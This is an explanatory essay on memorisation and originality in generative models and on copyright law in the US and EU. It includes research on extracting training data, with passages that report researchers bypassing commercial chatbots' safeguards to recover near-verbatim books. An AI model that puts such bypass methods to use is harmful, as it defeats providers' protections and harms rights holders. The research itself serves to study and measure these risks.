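# Originality and copyright when generative models imitate their training data, and the case for studying deviation

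## What does it mean for a generative model to imitate its training data?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of existing works, such as pictures, songs or texts, and then produces new items of the same sort. Examples include the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language models behind chatbots. Developers usually train these models to imitate the collection, that is, to produce works that follow the same patterns. Many of the works in these collections are under copyright, so imitation raises legal questions about copying as well as statistical questions about fitting a model to data. Several words, including "copy" and "original", have different meanings in statistics and copyright law.

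### Fitting one distribution to another

Many different pictures could satisfy a request for a picture of a horse, some more convincing than others. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, uses this example to explain why the field describes its target as a probability distribution, a rule that gives every possible picture a number, high for a believable horse and close to zero for static. The training distribution, P, describes what is common and what is rare among the works in the training data. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the network's own distribution, P′, is close to P. The model then generates a picture by drawing one at random from P′.

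"Close" needs a measure. A divergence, D(P, P′), is a number that is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they part. The standard choice, according to Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P, P′) = Σ P(x) log₂ ( P(x) / P′(x) )

The measure sums, over every kind of work x, the logarithm of the ratio of x's true share to the model's share, weighted by how common x is in the data.

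In a toy example of what this rewards, a collection is 40% portraits, 30% landscapes, 20% still lifes and 10% abstracts. A perfect imitator, asked for a thousand pictures, would produce about 400 portraits, 300 landscapes, 200 still lifes and 100 abstracts, and no other kind of picture. Here is how it compares with three imperfect generators.

| | Perfect imitator | Equal shares | Adds a fifth kind | Drops abstracts |
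|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Landscapes | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Still lifes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Abstracts | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| A fifth kind | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Divergence (bits) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | infinite |

The last column is infinite because the formula divides by the model's share, and the model's share of abstracts is zero. Lai and colleagues point out that this measure therefore pushes a model to cover everything in the data. The fourth column matters more for arguments about art because it shows that the measure treats invention like any other error. A model that devotes a tenth of its output to a kind of picture nobody has made before scores no better than one that merely gets the proportions wrong.

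The toy case also ignores differences between individual pictures, because it counts only kinds of picture. A generator could score a perfect zero by painting a new landscape each time or by repeating the same stored one, and the table would look the same. In practice, models are trained on individual works. Developers have only their collection, not the wider distribution it came from, so they maximise the average log-probability that the model gives to the works in the collection. Lai and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimising the divergence when the collection is large enough to stand in for the whole distribution. But for a finite collection of N different works, the model with the best possible score gives each work a probability of 1/N and everything else zero, so it can only reproduce works at random from the collection. Developers want the model to learn the wider pattern,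 and limits on the network and on training usually keep it from this extreme. Those limits do not always prevent memorisation, in which the model encodes a particular work strongly enough to be able to reproduce it.

In *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning*, Broad, Berns and colleagues (2021) note that some divergence between a model and its training data always remains when the data is as complex as images or language, and that the goal of all generative models is to reduce it. They concede that a generative model that does not model its training data is, in some respects, "an oxymoron". Their paper is nonetheless about active divergence, the methods artists and researchers use to make models depart from their training data on purpose.

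### How the main types of generator pursue the goal

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, learn to match the distribution of their training data by setting two networks against each other. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator to turn random noise into pictures and a discriminator to estimate the probability that a given picture came from the real data. The generator was trained to raise that estimate for its own pictures. They proved that, for any generator, the best possible discriminator rates a picture x at P(x) / (P(x) + P′(x)), where P is the distribution of the real data and P′ is the generator's. In the toy case, if a tenth of the real pictures are abstracts but a quarter of the generator's are, the discriminator rates an abstract at 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29, and the generator's next adjustment makes abstracts rarer.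 At the optimum, P′ equals P and the discriminator rates every picture at one half. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and actual GANs often collapsed into producing the same few outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues were already concerned about copying, and printed the nearest training example beside their samples to show that the network had not memorised the training set.

Diffusion models have since taken over much of image generation. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) traces how they improved on earlier results and became the foundation of many text-to-image systems. In training, the developer gradually adds random noise to a picture until only noise is left. The network learns to remove the noise one step at a time, typically by predicting what was added. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the learned steps, which produce coarse structure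 first and detail later. Lai and colleagues show that training on these predictions optimises a bound on the same log-probability as before, so the target is still P. Given a written prompt, the model draws from the distribution of pictures that go with those words instead of from all of P. Flow matching, a newer related method, learns a smooth path from noise to data and needs fewer steps.

Language models break a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learn to predict each token from those before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If nine in ten training passages that begin "once upon a" continue with "time", a perfect imitator continues that way nine times in ten. Developers can compute this product exactly, so they can maximise the probability of the training texts without the indirect methods that GANs and diffusion models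 need. The approach also works for pictures once a program has broken them into tokens, and Lu describes hybrids that combine it with diffusion.

Commercial generative models are usually trained to do more than imitate their data. Lai and colleagues describe a further stage in which developers tune a diffusion model on people's preferences between outputs, and language models commonly go through a similar stage. This tuning shifts the output towards what raters like, so the finished product follows its training distribution only roughly, though its abilities still come from fitting that distribution.

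### What copyright protects, and what counts as copying

Copyright protects expression, the particular form an author gives to ideas, but not the ideas themselves. A painter who shows a harbour at dawn holds the copyright in that painting, but others can paint the same subject. Copyright doesn't protect facts either, so others could repeat the history in President Ford's autobiography, but they needed permission to copy his descriptions of public figures.

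That example comes from an earlier case discussed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the leading American decision on originality. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist, which published directories for larger areas, asked for a licence to use the listings and used them anyway when Rural refused. Its directory contained 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. Although the copying was clear, Feist won. The Court held that infringement requires copying elements original to the plaintiff, and that names, towns and telephone numbers in alphabetical order are not original. It rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had protected such lists as a reward for the labour of compiling them.

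The Court also said that a work is original if its author created it independently and it has at least a minimal degree of creativity. It need not be new. The Court imagined two poets who compose identical poems without knowing of each other. Both poems are original even though neither is novel, and each poet can hold a copyright.

Resemblance alone does not establish infringement, since Feist copied from the directory without infringing and the second poet did not infringe despite writing a word-for-word match. Infringement also depends on where the resemblance came from and whether it lies in protected expression. An American plaintiff must therefore prove both that the defendant had access to the work and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to the original elements of the earlier one, as Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) explain in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative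 Models*. Substantial similarity is a matter of degree. It depends on whether the later work takes enough protected expression, and there is no fixed threshold of words or brushstrokes.

Generative models complicate the access part. The second poet is safe because they did not know the first poem. That excuse does not apply to a model whose training set contained the poem, even if the person typing the prompt has never heard of it. Vyas and colleagues also separate two moments at which infringement might occur: during training, when the developer copies works to learn from them, and during use, when an output may resemble one of them.

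Copying in the legal sense does not correspond neatly to imitation in the statistical sense. A generator that produces one training portrait over and over is a very poor imitator, with an infinite divergence, yet every output is a copy. A perfect imitator in the toy case could get all the proportions right without repeating any picture. The divergence, whether low or high, therefore does not settle whether a model has copied in the legal sense.

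Even where copying has taken protected expression, American law may excuse it as fair use. Under section 107, in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2008), courts must consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value.

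Courts cannot apply the fair use factors as a formula. The House committee behind the 1976 Copyright Act wrote that no real definition of fair use had ever emerged and that each case must be decided on its own facts. The committee, which had photocopiers in mind, did not want to freeze the doctrine, "especially during a period of rapid technological change".

European Union law words the originality test differently, requiring a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. The EU's Court of Justice has developed this standard since its *Infopaq* judgment of 2009, and returned to it in December 2025 in a dispute over dining tables and modular shelving. To be protected, such an object must express free and creative choices that reflect the author's personality (Court of Justice of the EU, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements*, 2025). Choices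 dictated by technical constraints do not count, and neither do free choices that leave no personal imprint. Infringement depends on whether creative elements of the work reappear in recognisable form in the later one, not on whether the two give the same overall visual impression.

### Three meanings of "original"

In American law, a work is original if someone made it independently and with a little creativity. European law also requires the author's personal stamp, but it requires no more newness than American law does. Novelty is difference from what already exists, and the term means little until someone specifies how to measure that difference. The next landscape in the toy case has no novelty if we count kinds of picture, but it may have plenty if we compare individual pictures. When critics call a painter original, they are usually praising the work for an achievement, such as introducing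 a way of painting that others then follow.

Courts have tried to keep originality separate from merit and novelty. The U.S. Supreme Court required only a creative spark, "no matter how crude, humble or obvious", which rules out a test of merit. In the furniture case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that display in museums and recognition among professionals may be relevant but are never decisive. Novelty is a condition of European design law, which protects the look of products for a shorter time than copyright. IPPT's case summary, *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), summarises the court as warning that novelty and originality "must not be confused". However, a commentary on the case, Wolters Kluwer's *Author’s own personality reflected in works of applied art*, criticises the court for writing of "new creative elements", because newness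 is not part of the copyright test.

The slip does more harm in arguments about AI. One familiar argument holds that a model only reproduces the statistics of its data, so nothing it makes can be original. If "original" means a new kind of picture, the toy case supports the argument, at least for a perfect imitator. If it means a new individual picture, the argument is false, since the same imitator can paint landscapes that nobody has painted. As a legal claim, the argument applies the wrong test, because copyright law does not require novelty; the harder legal problem is whether a machine's output has an author at all. The opposite argument, that an output deserves copyright because it matches no existing work, also relies on novelty, a test that even a screen of random static would pass.

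Several questions need separate answers. The factual question is how much generators copy and how much they produce anew. The legal questions are when a model or its output is an unlawful copy, whether training on protected works is lawful, whether imitating a style takes anything that belongs to someone, and whether a generated work can be original. The cultural question is how imitation affects the value and variety of art. If the trouble lies in the goal of matching P, we can also ask whether a generator can depart from P by a chosen and measurable amount, whether that would stop it from copying particular works, and whether studying such departures would help with the legal and cultural disputes.

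## How much do generative models copy, and how much do they produce anew?

Most of what generative models produce does not closely match any single training work, but a few works are exceptions. For example, one language model can write out nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from a prompt of a few words. People arguing publicly about copying often cite only one of these facts. How much copying researchers find also depends on what they count as a copy.

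### Measuring memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a work if its weights encode it, and extraction means getting all or part of that work out of the model. Researchers can't read the work directly from the weights, so they mostly infer memorisation from extraction. A long verbatim passage in the output shows that the weights encode it, but a failed extraction doesn't show that the work wasn't memorised, because the researcher may have used the wrong prompt.

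The standard test for text takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), 50 tokens, or about 37 words, is the minimum length that the field accepts as evidence. A finer version of the test computes the probability of the correct continuation instead of checking a single attempt. If a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the model will produce it about once in 200 attempts.

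Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if this probability is at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. Prose that was not in a model's training data scores far below this threshold. When they ran the test on a novel published after the model's training, no passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached even 10⁻¹³%.

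Short matches are much weaker evidence of copying than long ones. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. The model reproduced the next ten tokens word for word for 7.54% of the training passages. But the same test would also flag about 1.84% of passages the model had never seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was just predictable writing. With 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

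*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) raises a different objection, that a model can sometimes complete a passage exactly even though its training data contains none of that passage's word sequences. Cooper and colleagues reply that such experiments overlook near-duplicates left in the training data, and that the useful comparison is between training text and similar unseen text tested the same way. This reply seems right for long passages, since unseen prose almost never passes the test.

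To detect copied pictures, researchers search for near-duplicates, because a copy may differ slightly from the original in every pixel and exact matching would miss it. A program compares each generated picture with the training pictures, either pixel by pixel or using a list of numbers that describes each picture's features, and returns the closest match. Researchers then decide how similar the two pictures must be to count as a copy, and different teams have set very different thresholds.

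### Early counts from image generators

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) counted a generated image as replicating its training data if it contained an object, in the foreground or background, that also appeared in a training image with only minor changes. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the captions of 9,000 random training images and looked for training images that matched the outputs. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 on their similarity scale, and they saw a significant amount of copying above that level. Some outputs reused a whole scene and others only a background. Adding the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced a particular sofa from the training data about a fifth of the time.

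The true rate was probably higher, since the team could search only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the model's training data. But the same team found no significant copying in 100,000 pictures from another diffusion model, trained on the ImageNet collection.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for the worst cases of copying. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. New pictures should vary from one attempt to the next, so they flagged captions for which at least ten of the 500 pictures were nearly identical. They then compared the flagged pictures with the training images and found 94 that met a strict limit on pixel distance. A recognisable new photograph of Barack Obama did not count, because it was not nearly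 identical to any one training photograph.

These two results are hard to compare, and neither is an overall copying rate for Stable Diffusion. Somepalli and colleagues measured the share of outputs that contained copying, using ordinary captions and a loose standard that counted reused objects. Nasr and colleagues measured the share of targeted works that were copied, about one in 3,700, using the works most likely to be copied and requiring a nearly pixel-perfect match.

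Nasr and colleagues also recovered 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images from Imagen, which Google had not released. They attributed the higher rate to Imagen's larger size and longer training on less data, although testing only the most-duplicated images may explain part of the gap.

Later systems also produced near-copies. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, among others. Some were what he called template verbatims, which reproduce a training picture largely intact but vary in places, so a search must mask out those places to find the match. All these counts describe models that are now several years old, and they do not give a rate for the image generators of 2026. They are also weak evidence of what an ordinary user would encounter. As *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable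 Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, the extraction methods relied on help such as known captions, access to the training set or large-scale filtering of outputs.

### Duplication and other causes

The training goal suggests why repeated works are at greater risk of being copied. If one work appears k times among N items, its share in the best-scoring model rises from 1/N to k/N, and training also has k times as many occasions to fit it. Consistent with this, Somepalli and colleagues found that the training images behind the closest matches appeared 34.1 times each on average, compared with 11.6 times for a randomly chosen image.

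But they called duplication an incomplete explanation. Their own models copied heavily when trained on small collections that were unlikely to contain duplicates. With 300 or 3,000 celebrity faces, the models reproduced training pictures outright, while with the full collection of about 30,000 they produced similar but not identical faces. If every image in a collection appeared a thousand times, the shares k/N would all be equal again, and the same amount of training should produce the same model. Uneven repetition therefore matters more than repetition itself. They suspected that copying came from uneven repetition combined with text prompting and training long enough to overfit part of the data.

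A work can also be at risk of being copied because it is unusual. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 500 images least like anything else in Imagen's training data and recovered three, each of which appeared in the data only once. The same method recovered none of 10,000 similarly unusual images from Stable Diffusion's training data.

The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation, though Webster had earlier found near-copies in systems whose developers had already removed duplicates. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) found that more training data lowers memorisation and that larger models memorise more. Developers have been increasing both the amount of training data and the size of models, so it is hard to predict from these findings alone whether newer generators copy more or less.

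### Books in open-weight language models

Recent evidence for text is much better. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers are known to have trained on. They chose half of the books at random and the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and measured how much of the text fell inside at least one passage that the model could complete.

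Most models had memorised almost nothing of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which could complete passages covering about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of *1984*. The table compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Each figure is the share of the book that a model can reproduce, in 50-token pieces, with at least the stated probability.

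| Model | Harry Potter, 1% | Harry Potter, 50% | Sandman Slim, 1% | Sandman Slim, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on Books3, so having a book in the training data does not determine whether a model memorises it. Model size does not determine it either. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B covered about 4% and 6%, though their developers have not disclosed whether they used Books3. Within the Llama family, newer versions usually memorised more of specific books than older ones in the same size class.

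The amount of copying measured can depend heavily on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when the prompts were 50 tokens long and nearly 80% when they were 800. A low score on the standard test is therefore only a lower bound on how much a model can reproduce, and the true amount is sometimes much higher.

Prompting a model to complete a passage from the text just before it requires already having the book. To test whether Llama 3.1 70B could write out a whole book without such prompts, the team gave it a fragment of Harry Potter's first line and had it continue from its own output, with a small fix at the chapter breaks. It produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The team describes this as an extreme case that is not typical of the other books they tested.

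### How a low average can hide a whole book

Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. A model can have a rate this low and still have memorised whole novels, as an example with a small invented library shows.

Suppose the library holds 1,000 books of 1,000 passages each, or a million passages in all. A model has memorised 960 passages from one famous novel and five from each of the other books.

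| | Passages | Memorised | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The famous novel | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |
| The other 999 books | 999,000 | 4,995 | 0.5% |
| Whole library | 1,000,000 | 5,955 | 0.6% |

A researcher who tests 1,000 passages at random will find about six that the model has memorised. On average only one of those will come from the famous novel, so the result will not look alarming. If the developer then removes every trace of the novel from the model, the average for the remaining books will be 0.5%, which a sample of that size could hardly distinguish from the original 0.6%. The novelist's claim that the model holds nearly all of the book and the developer's claim that it memorises well under 1% of its training data are therefore both true.

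The real measurements differ slightly from this toy example because the overlapping windows give each part of a book several chances to count. That effect is far too small to explain a gap between 0.6% and 96%. Copyright disputes concern particular works, so the average is usually the wrong number for them.

A model can also memorise more than it will realistically output. In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared each of several books with a later book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training. They removed quotations that the model might have seen elsewhere, then counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than anything in the later book. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet only 12.3% of the novel consisted of passages that the model would reproduce verbatim, with 95% certainty, within 100,000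 attempts. Some of the rest were so improbable that a user could run the model for longer than the age of the universe without seeing them. This difference matters to whether the weights themselves are legally a copy, regardless of what the model outputs.

### Commercial models

Companies that sell access to language models add safeguards against reproducing protected text, so results from open-weight models do not directly apply to their systems. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. Grok 3, from xAI, produced 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel, including one block of more than 6,000 words, and the researchers encountered no safeguards. They obtained between 4% and 96% of the same book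 from the other three systems by getting round the safeguards.

As with the open-weight models, the results varied enormously by title. Grok 3 yielded only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was still about 3,700 words. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The team also tried a novel published after all four models had finished training and, as expected, failed to extract it. Because they tuned the settings separately for each system and mostly reported the best run, the figures show what was possible in 2025 but can't be used to rank the companies, which have since released newer models.

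*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger, disputed claim that commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books after the researchers bypassed the models' safeguards. Cooper, who led the open-weight book study and has a competing measure, objects that this figure counts any run of five matching words, so "two cups on the table" would qualify. The prompts also revealed some of the wording, so a capable model could reassemble a short phrase without having memorised it. Liu and colleagues reported coverage of 20–51% in 24 of the 243 results, even though no output in those 24 matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

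Cooper also complained that the paper did not report how long the matches were. A later version does, and it largely supports the objection, because between 77% and 90% of the covered text, depending on the experiment, lay in runs of only five to nine words. For one book, *Coraline*, however, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of the text, and neither coincidence nor a prompt that gave away the wording explains matches of that length. The later version also adds checks against unrelated books, which help to estimate chance matches but do not test how much the prompts gave away. The headline percentage is therefore a poor estimate of how much the models memorise in general, though there is strong evidence that they memorised a few books extensively.

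All these experiments set out to find copying. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) instead examined what models produce when nobody is trying to extract training data. The share of text that also appeared verbatim on the internet ranged from about 7% for Gemini to over 15% for Claude 3 Opus, and real conversations gave similar rates. Most outputs overlapped little, and some of the overlap will have been stock phrasing, but a few outputs reproduced very long stretches. The amount also depended on what the user asked the model to write. These are 2024 models, so the figures give only a rough idea of ordinary use today.

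### Why diffusion models make anything new

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) start from the fact that a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could produce only its training images. The puzzle is why diffusion models don't always copy.

To remove noise from a picture, a perfect model would consider which training image the noisy picture probably came from. It would give each training image i a weight:

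Wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ² / 2σ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the noisy picture and training image i, after scaling the image to match that stage of the process, and σ² is the amount of noise remaining. The model then moves the picture towards the training images in proportion to their weights.

With only two training images, A and B, a noisy picture might have a squared distance of 1.0 from A and 1.2 from B. When σ² is 0.5, A's weight is 0.55 and the picture moves towards a blend of the two. If the distances stay the same, A's weight rises to 0.73 when σ² falls to 0.1, and exceeds 0.9999 at 0.01. In practice, each step towards A also changes the distances and raises A's weight further, until the picture becomes an exact copy of A.

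Real networks can't carry out this calculation, and Kamb and Ganguli argue that two limitations explain much of what they do instead. In the convolutional networks they studied, small filters compute the change to each pixel from only the neighbourhood around it. The network also applies the same filters everywhere, so it treats a patch of texture in much the same way wherever the patch appears. The best possible strategy they derived under these restrictions uses weights of the same form as before, but with a separate set for each neighbourhood. One corner of the picture can therefore move towards a patch from one training image while another moves towards a patch from a different image.

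The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally. If a picture had 16 independent regions and each could follow any of 100 training images, there would be 100¹⁶, or 10³², combinations. Neighbouring patches have to agree where they meet, which rules out most of these, but the number left can still be far larger than the training set. This variety depends on restricting the network to neighbourhoods, because a network that treated all positions alike but had access to the whole picture would produce only shifted copies of its training images.

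The theory is unusually convincing because it predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli compared the output of their formula, which needs no training, with the output of trained networks given the same starting noise, using four standard sets of small images. After they fitted one quantity, the size of the neighbourhood at each stage, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best networks, where 1 would be a perfect match. The theory also explains why image generators are prone to drawing the wrong number of limbs, a well-known fault. Late in the process, each neighbourhood is too small for the network to determine how many limbs the picture already has.

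The agreement fell to about 0.77 for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Large text-to-image systems handle far more complex pictures and prompts than these small networks, so the theory should not be read as a full account of them. Still, it suggests that copying and novelty lie on a single scale. If the neighbourhood grows to cover the whole picture, and the network no longer treats all positions alike, the formula again reproduces training images. If the neighbourhood shrinks, the pieces get smaller and the whole picture looks less like any one source. An output can therefore be new as a whole while every small part of it closely resembles something in the training data. The objects and backgrounds that Somepalli and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion's outputs look like larger pieces of the same kind, though the theory was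 not designed to explain them.

The length of training affects how much a model copies, as does the design of the network. Bonnaire and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, attribute the absence of memorisation to "implicit dynamical regularization", meaning that the course of training keeps a model from fitting individual items. On this view, whether a model copies depends partly on when its developer stops training. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, for example, a model trained on 50,000 three-dimensional objects stopped improving on new prompts after about 200,000 steps, and further training increased memorisation.

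If that pattern holds generally, developers could avoid some copying by stopping training in time, without giving up much. But when Nasr and colleagues checked small image models at successive stages of training, they found that traces of individual training images grew as picture quality improved. While wrongly flagging only 1% of other images, they could identify 7% of the training images at the start and nearly 100% with the best models. Detecting that a model was trained on a picture is much easier than making it reproduce the picture, so a model may carry traces of almost everything it trained on and still copy very little of it.

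## When is a model, or what it produces, an unlawful copy?

A model's output could be an unlawful copy, and so could its weights. The usual legal tests work fairly well for outputs, because a court can compare an output with the plaintiff's work, but nobody can read a song or see a photograph in a list of weights. Courts in London and Munich, ruling a week apart in November 2025, reached opposite results on whether the model in each case was itself a copy.

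### Comparing an output with an earlier work

An American court first asks whether the defendant copied the work. Direct proof is rare, so plaintiffs usually try to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. Access is easy to show if the work was in the training data, though plaintiffs may need a court order to find out what the data contained. A long verbatim match between the output and the work makes coincidence very unlikely.

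The court then asks whether the output takes enough protected expression to be substantially similar. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the test varies by region. Federal courts in California compare the works objectively and then consider how a lay observer would respond to them. Federal courts in New York ask whether the defendant took too much of what pleases a lay audience. Neither test requires an exact match, and copying a small part of a long work can be enough if that part contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression.

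Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a pop song, and it writes out two verses with one word changed. If the lyrics were in its training data, the copyright owner has an easy case. Nobody would believe the match was accidental, the words are the songwriter's expression, and changing one of them makes no difference. A single stock phrase from the chorus might be treated differently, because it may be too short or too common to protect.

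If an image generator drew Bart Simpson in a scene that no episode contains, a search for near-duplicates would find nothing, and the strict test that found 94 copied images in Stable Diffusion would not count this one. But American courts protect a sufficiently distinctive character as expression in its own right, so a new pose or background does not avoid infringement, although anyone may use the general idea of a cheeky boy on a skateboard. Pixel-based counts of copying can therefore miss the outputs that film studios care about most.

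An infringement claim is much harder to win when the generated picture is merely similar. If a generated watercolour of a harbour has the same subject, mood and range of colours as a painter's work, the painter may easily prove access, but the claim will probably fail on substantial similarity because the pictures share mostly ideas and style. The claim is stronger if the generated picture repeats something specific, such as the painter's arrangement of boats.

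Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, think that the substantial similarity test suits generative AI badly, because a generator can closely imitate a style without copying content. They propose that an output should infringe a work if the generator could not have produced the output without that work in its training data. This would be a large change, because dependence on an earlier work is not enough to establish infringement under present law. Rural lost its copyright suit against Feist even though Feist could not have printed Rural's four fictitious telephone listings without Rural's directory.

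### American cases about outputs

Most of the more than 100 pending American copyright lawsuits over generative AI challenge training, but Lemley and Cooper note that a growing number concern outputs. In *New York Times v. Microsoft*, a federal court in New York refused in 2025 to dismiss a claim that the defendants' language models had produced text substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works. The same court ruled similarly that year in *In re OpenAI*. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to infringement, so the plaintiffs still have to prove them.

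Courts have been much less receptive to the broader theory that everything a model produces infringes the works it trained on. American copyright includes the right to make derivative works, such as translations and film adaptations. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs argued that every output of OpenAI's language models was an infringing derivative work because the models had trained on their books. That theory would cover even outputs unrelated to the books, such as a soup recipe. A federal court in California dismissed the claim in 2024, and a New York court dismissed a similar one in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* in May 2026.

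Some plaintiffs have also argued that the model itself is a derivative work of everything in its training data. Courts rejected this argument in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where the judge called it "nonsensical". According to Lemley and Cooper, they rejected it because a derivative work infringes only if it is substantially similar to the protected expression in the original, so a plaintiff who relies on the derivative-work right must still compare the works. Lemley and Cooper disclose that Lemley has represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He had no clients as of July 2026.

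The main test for image generators is the Hollywood studios' case against Midjourney. Disney and Universal sued in 2025 because Midjourney's models could generate characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, and Warner Bros. sued a few months later (Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*). The court has since combined the suits. Midjourney argues that training on pictures of the characters is fair use. The studios' lead lawyer has said they only want to stop Midjourney copying their films and shows, not to shut it down.

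On 29 September 2026, while the parties were still gathering evidence, a magistrate judge approved an agreement on how Midjourney would hand over its training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The studios' lawyers are to receive all the images and videos used to train Midjourney's video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, along with their captions. Someone at Midjourney must also declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The studios should then be able to prove access directly instead of inferring it from the outputs, and to search for the training images closest to any output they complain about.

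### Who is liable, the user or the provider?

An infringing output results from both the user typing a prompt and the provider training and running the model. American law distinguishes direct infringement, which is making the copy, from contributory infringement, which is helping or encouraging someone else to make it. A direct infringer need not know that the work exists, so in principle a user could infringe the copyright in a song they had never heard. But courts generally look for a volitional act, meaning conduct that caused the copying, and it is debatable whether the user performed that act by typing the prompt or the provider did by running the system that generated the text.

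If the user is the one who made the copy, the plaintiff has to rely on contributory infringement to hold the company liable. That became harder in March 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court limited such liability for internet service providers in a case involving Cox. Midjourney relied on that decision in July when it asked the court to reject the studios' contributory claim. The studios replied in August that the decision does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. PayAuthors listed the motion as pending in October. A win for Midjourney would narrow the case but not end it, because the motion does not challenge the claim that Midjourney itself copied.

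In the Munich case, OpenAI argued that users alone were responsible for its chatbot's output. The court disagreed and held OpenAI responsible as the developer and provider of the models, as CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* adds that simple prompts did not shift liability to the user. That seems right when the user only asks for a song's lyrics, since every line of the answer comes from the model. It is less obvious when the user pastes in half the lyrics or works hard to get round the safeguards, as researchers did to extract books from commercial systems.

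The EU's Court of Justice is considering a related question. According to its *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling*, a Hungarian court asked in 2025 about a Google chatbot that displayed text partly identical to a press publisher's website. In November 2026, Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported that an adviser to the court had suggested Google could be liable for infringing responses from Gemini. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to.

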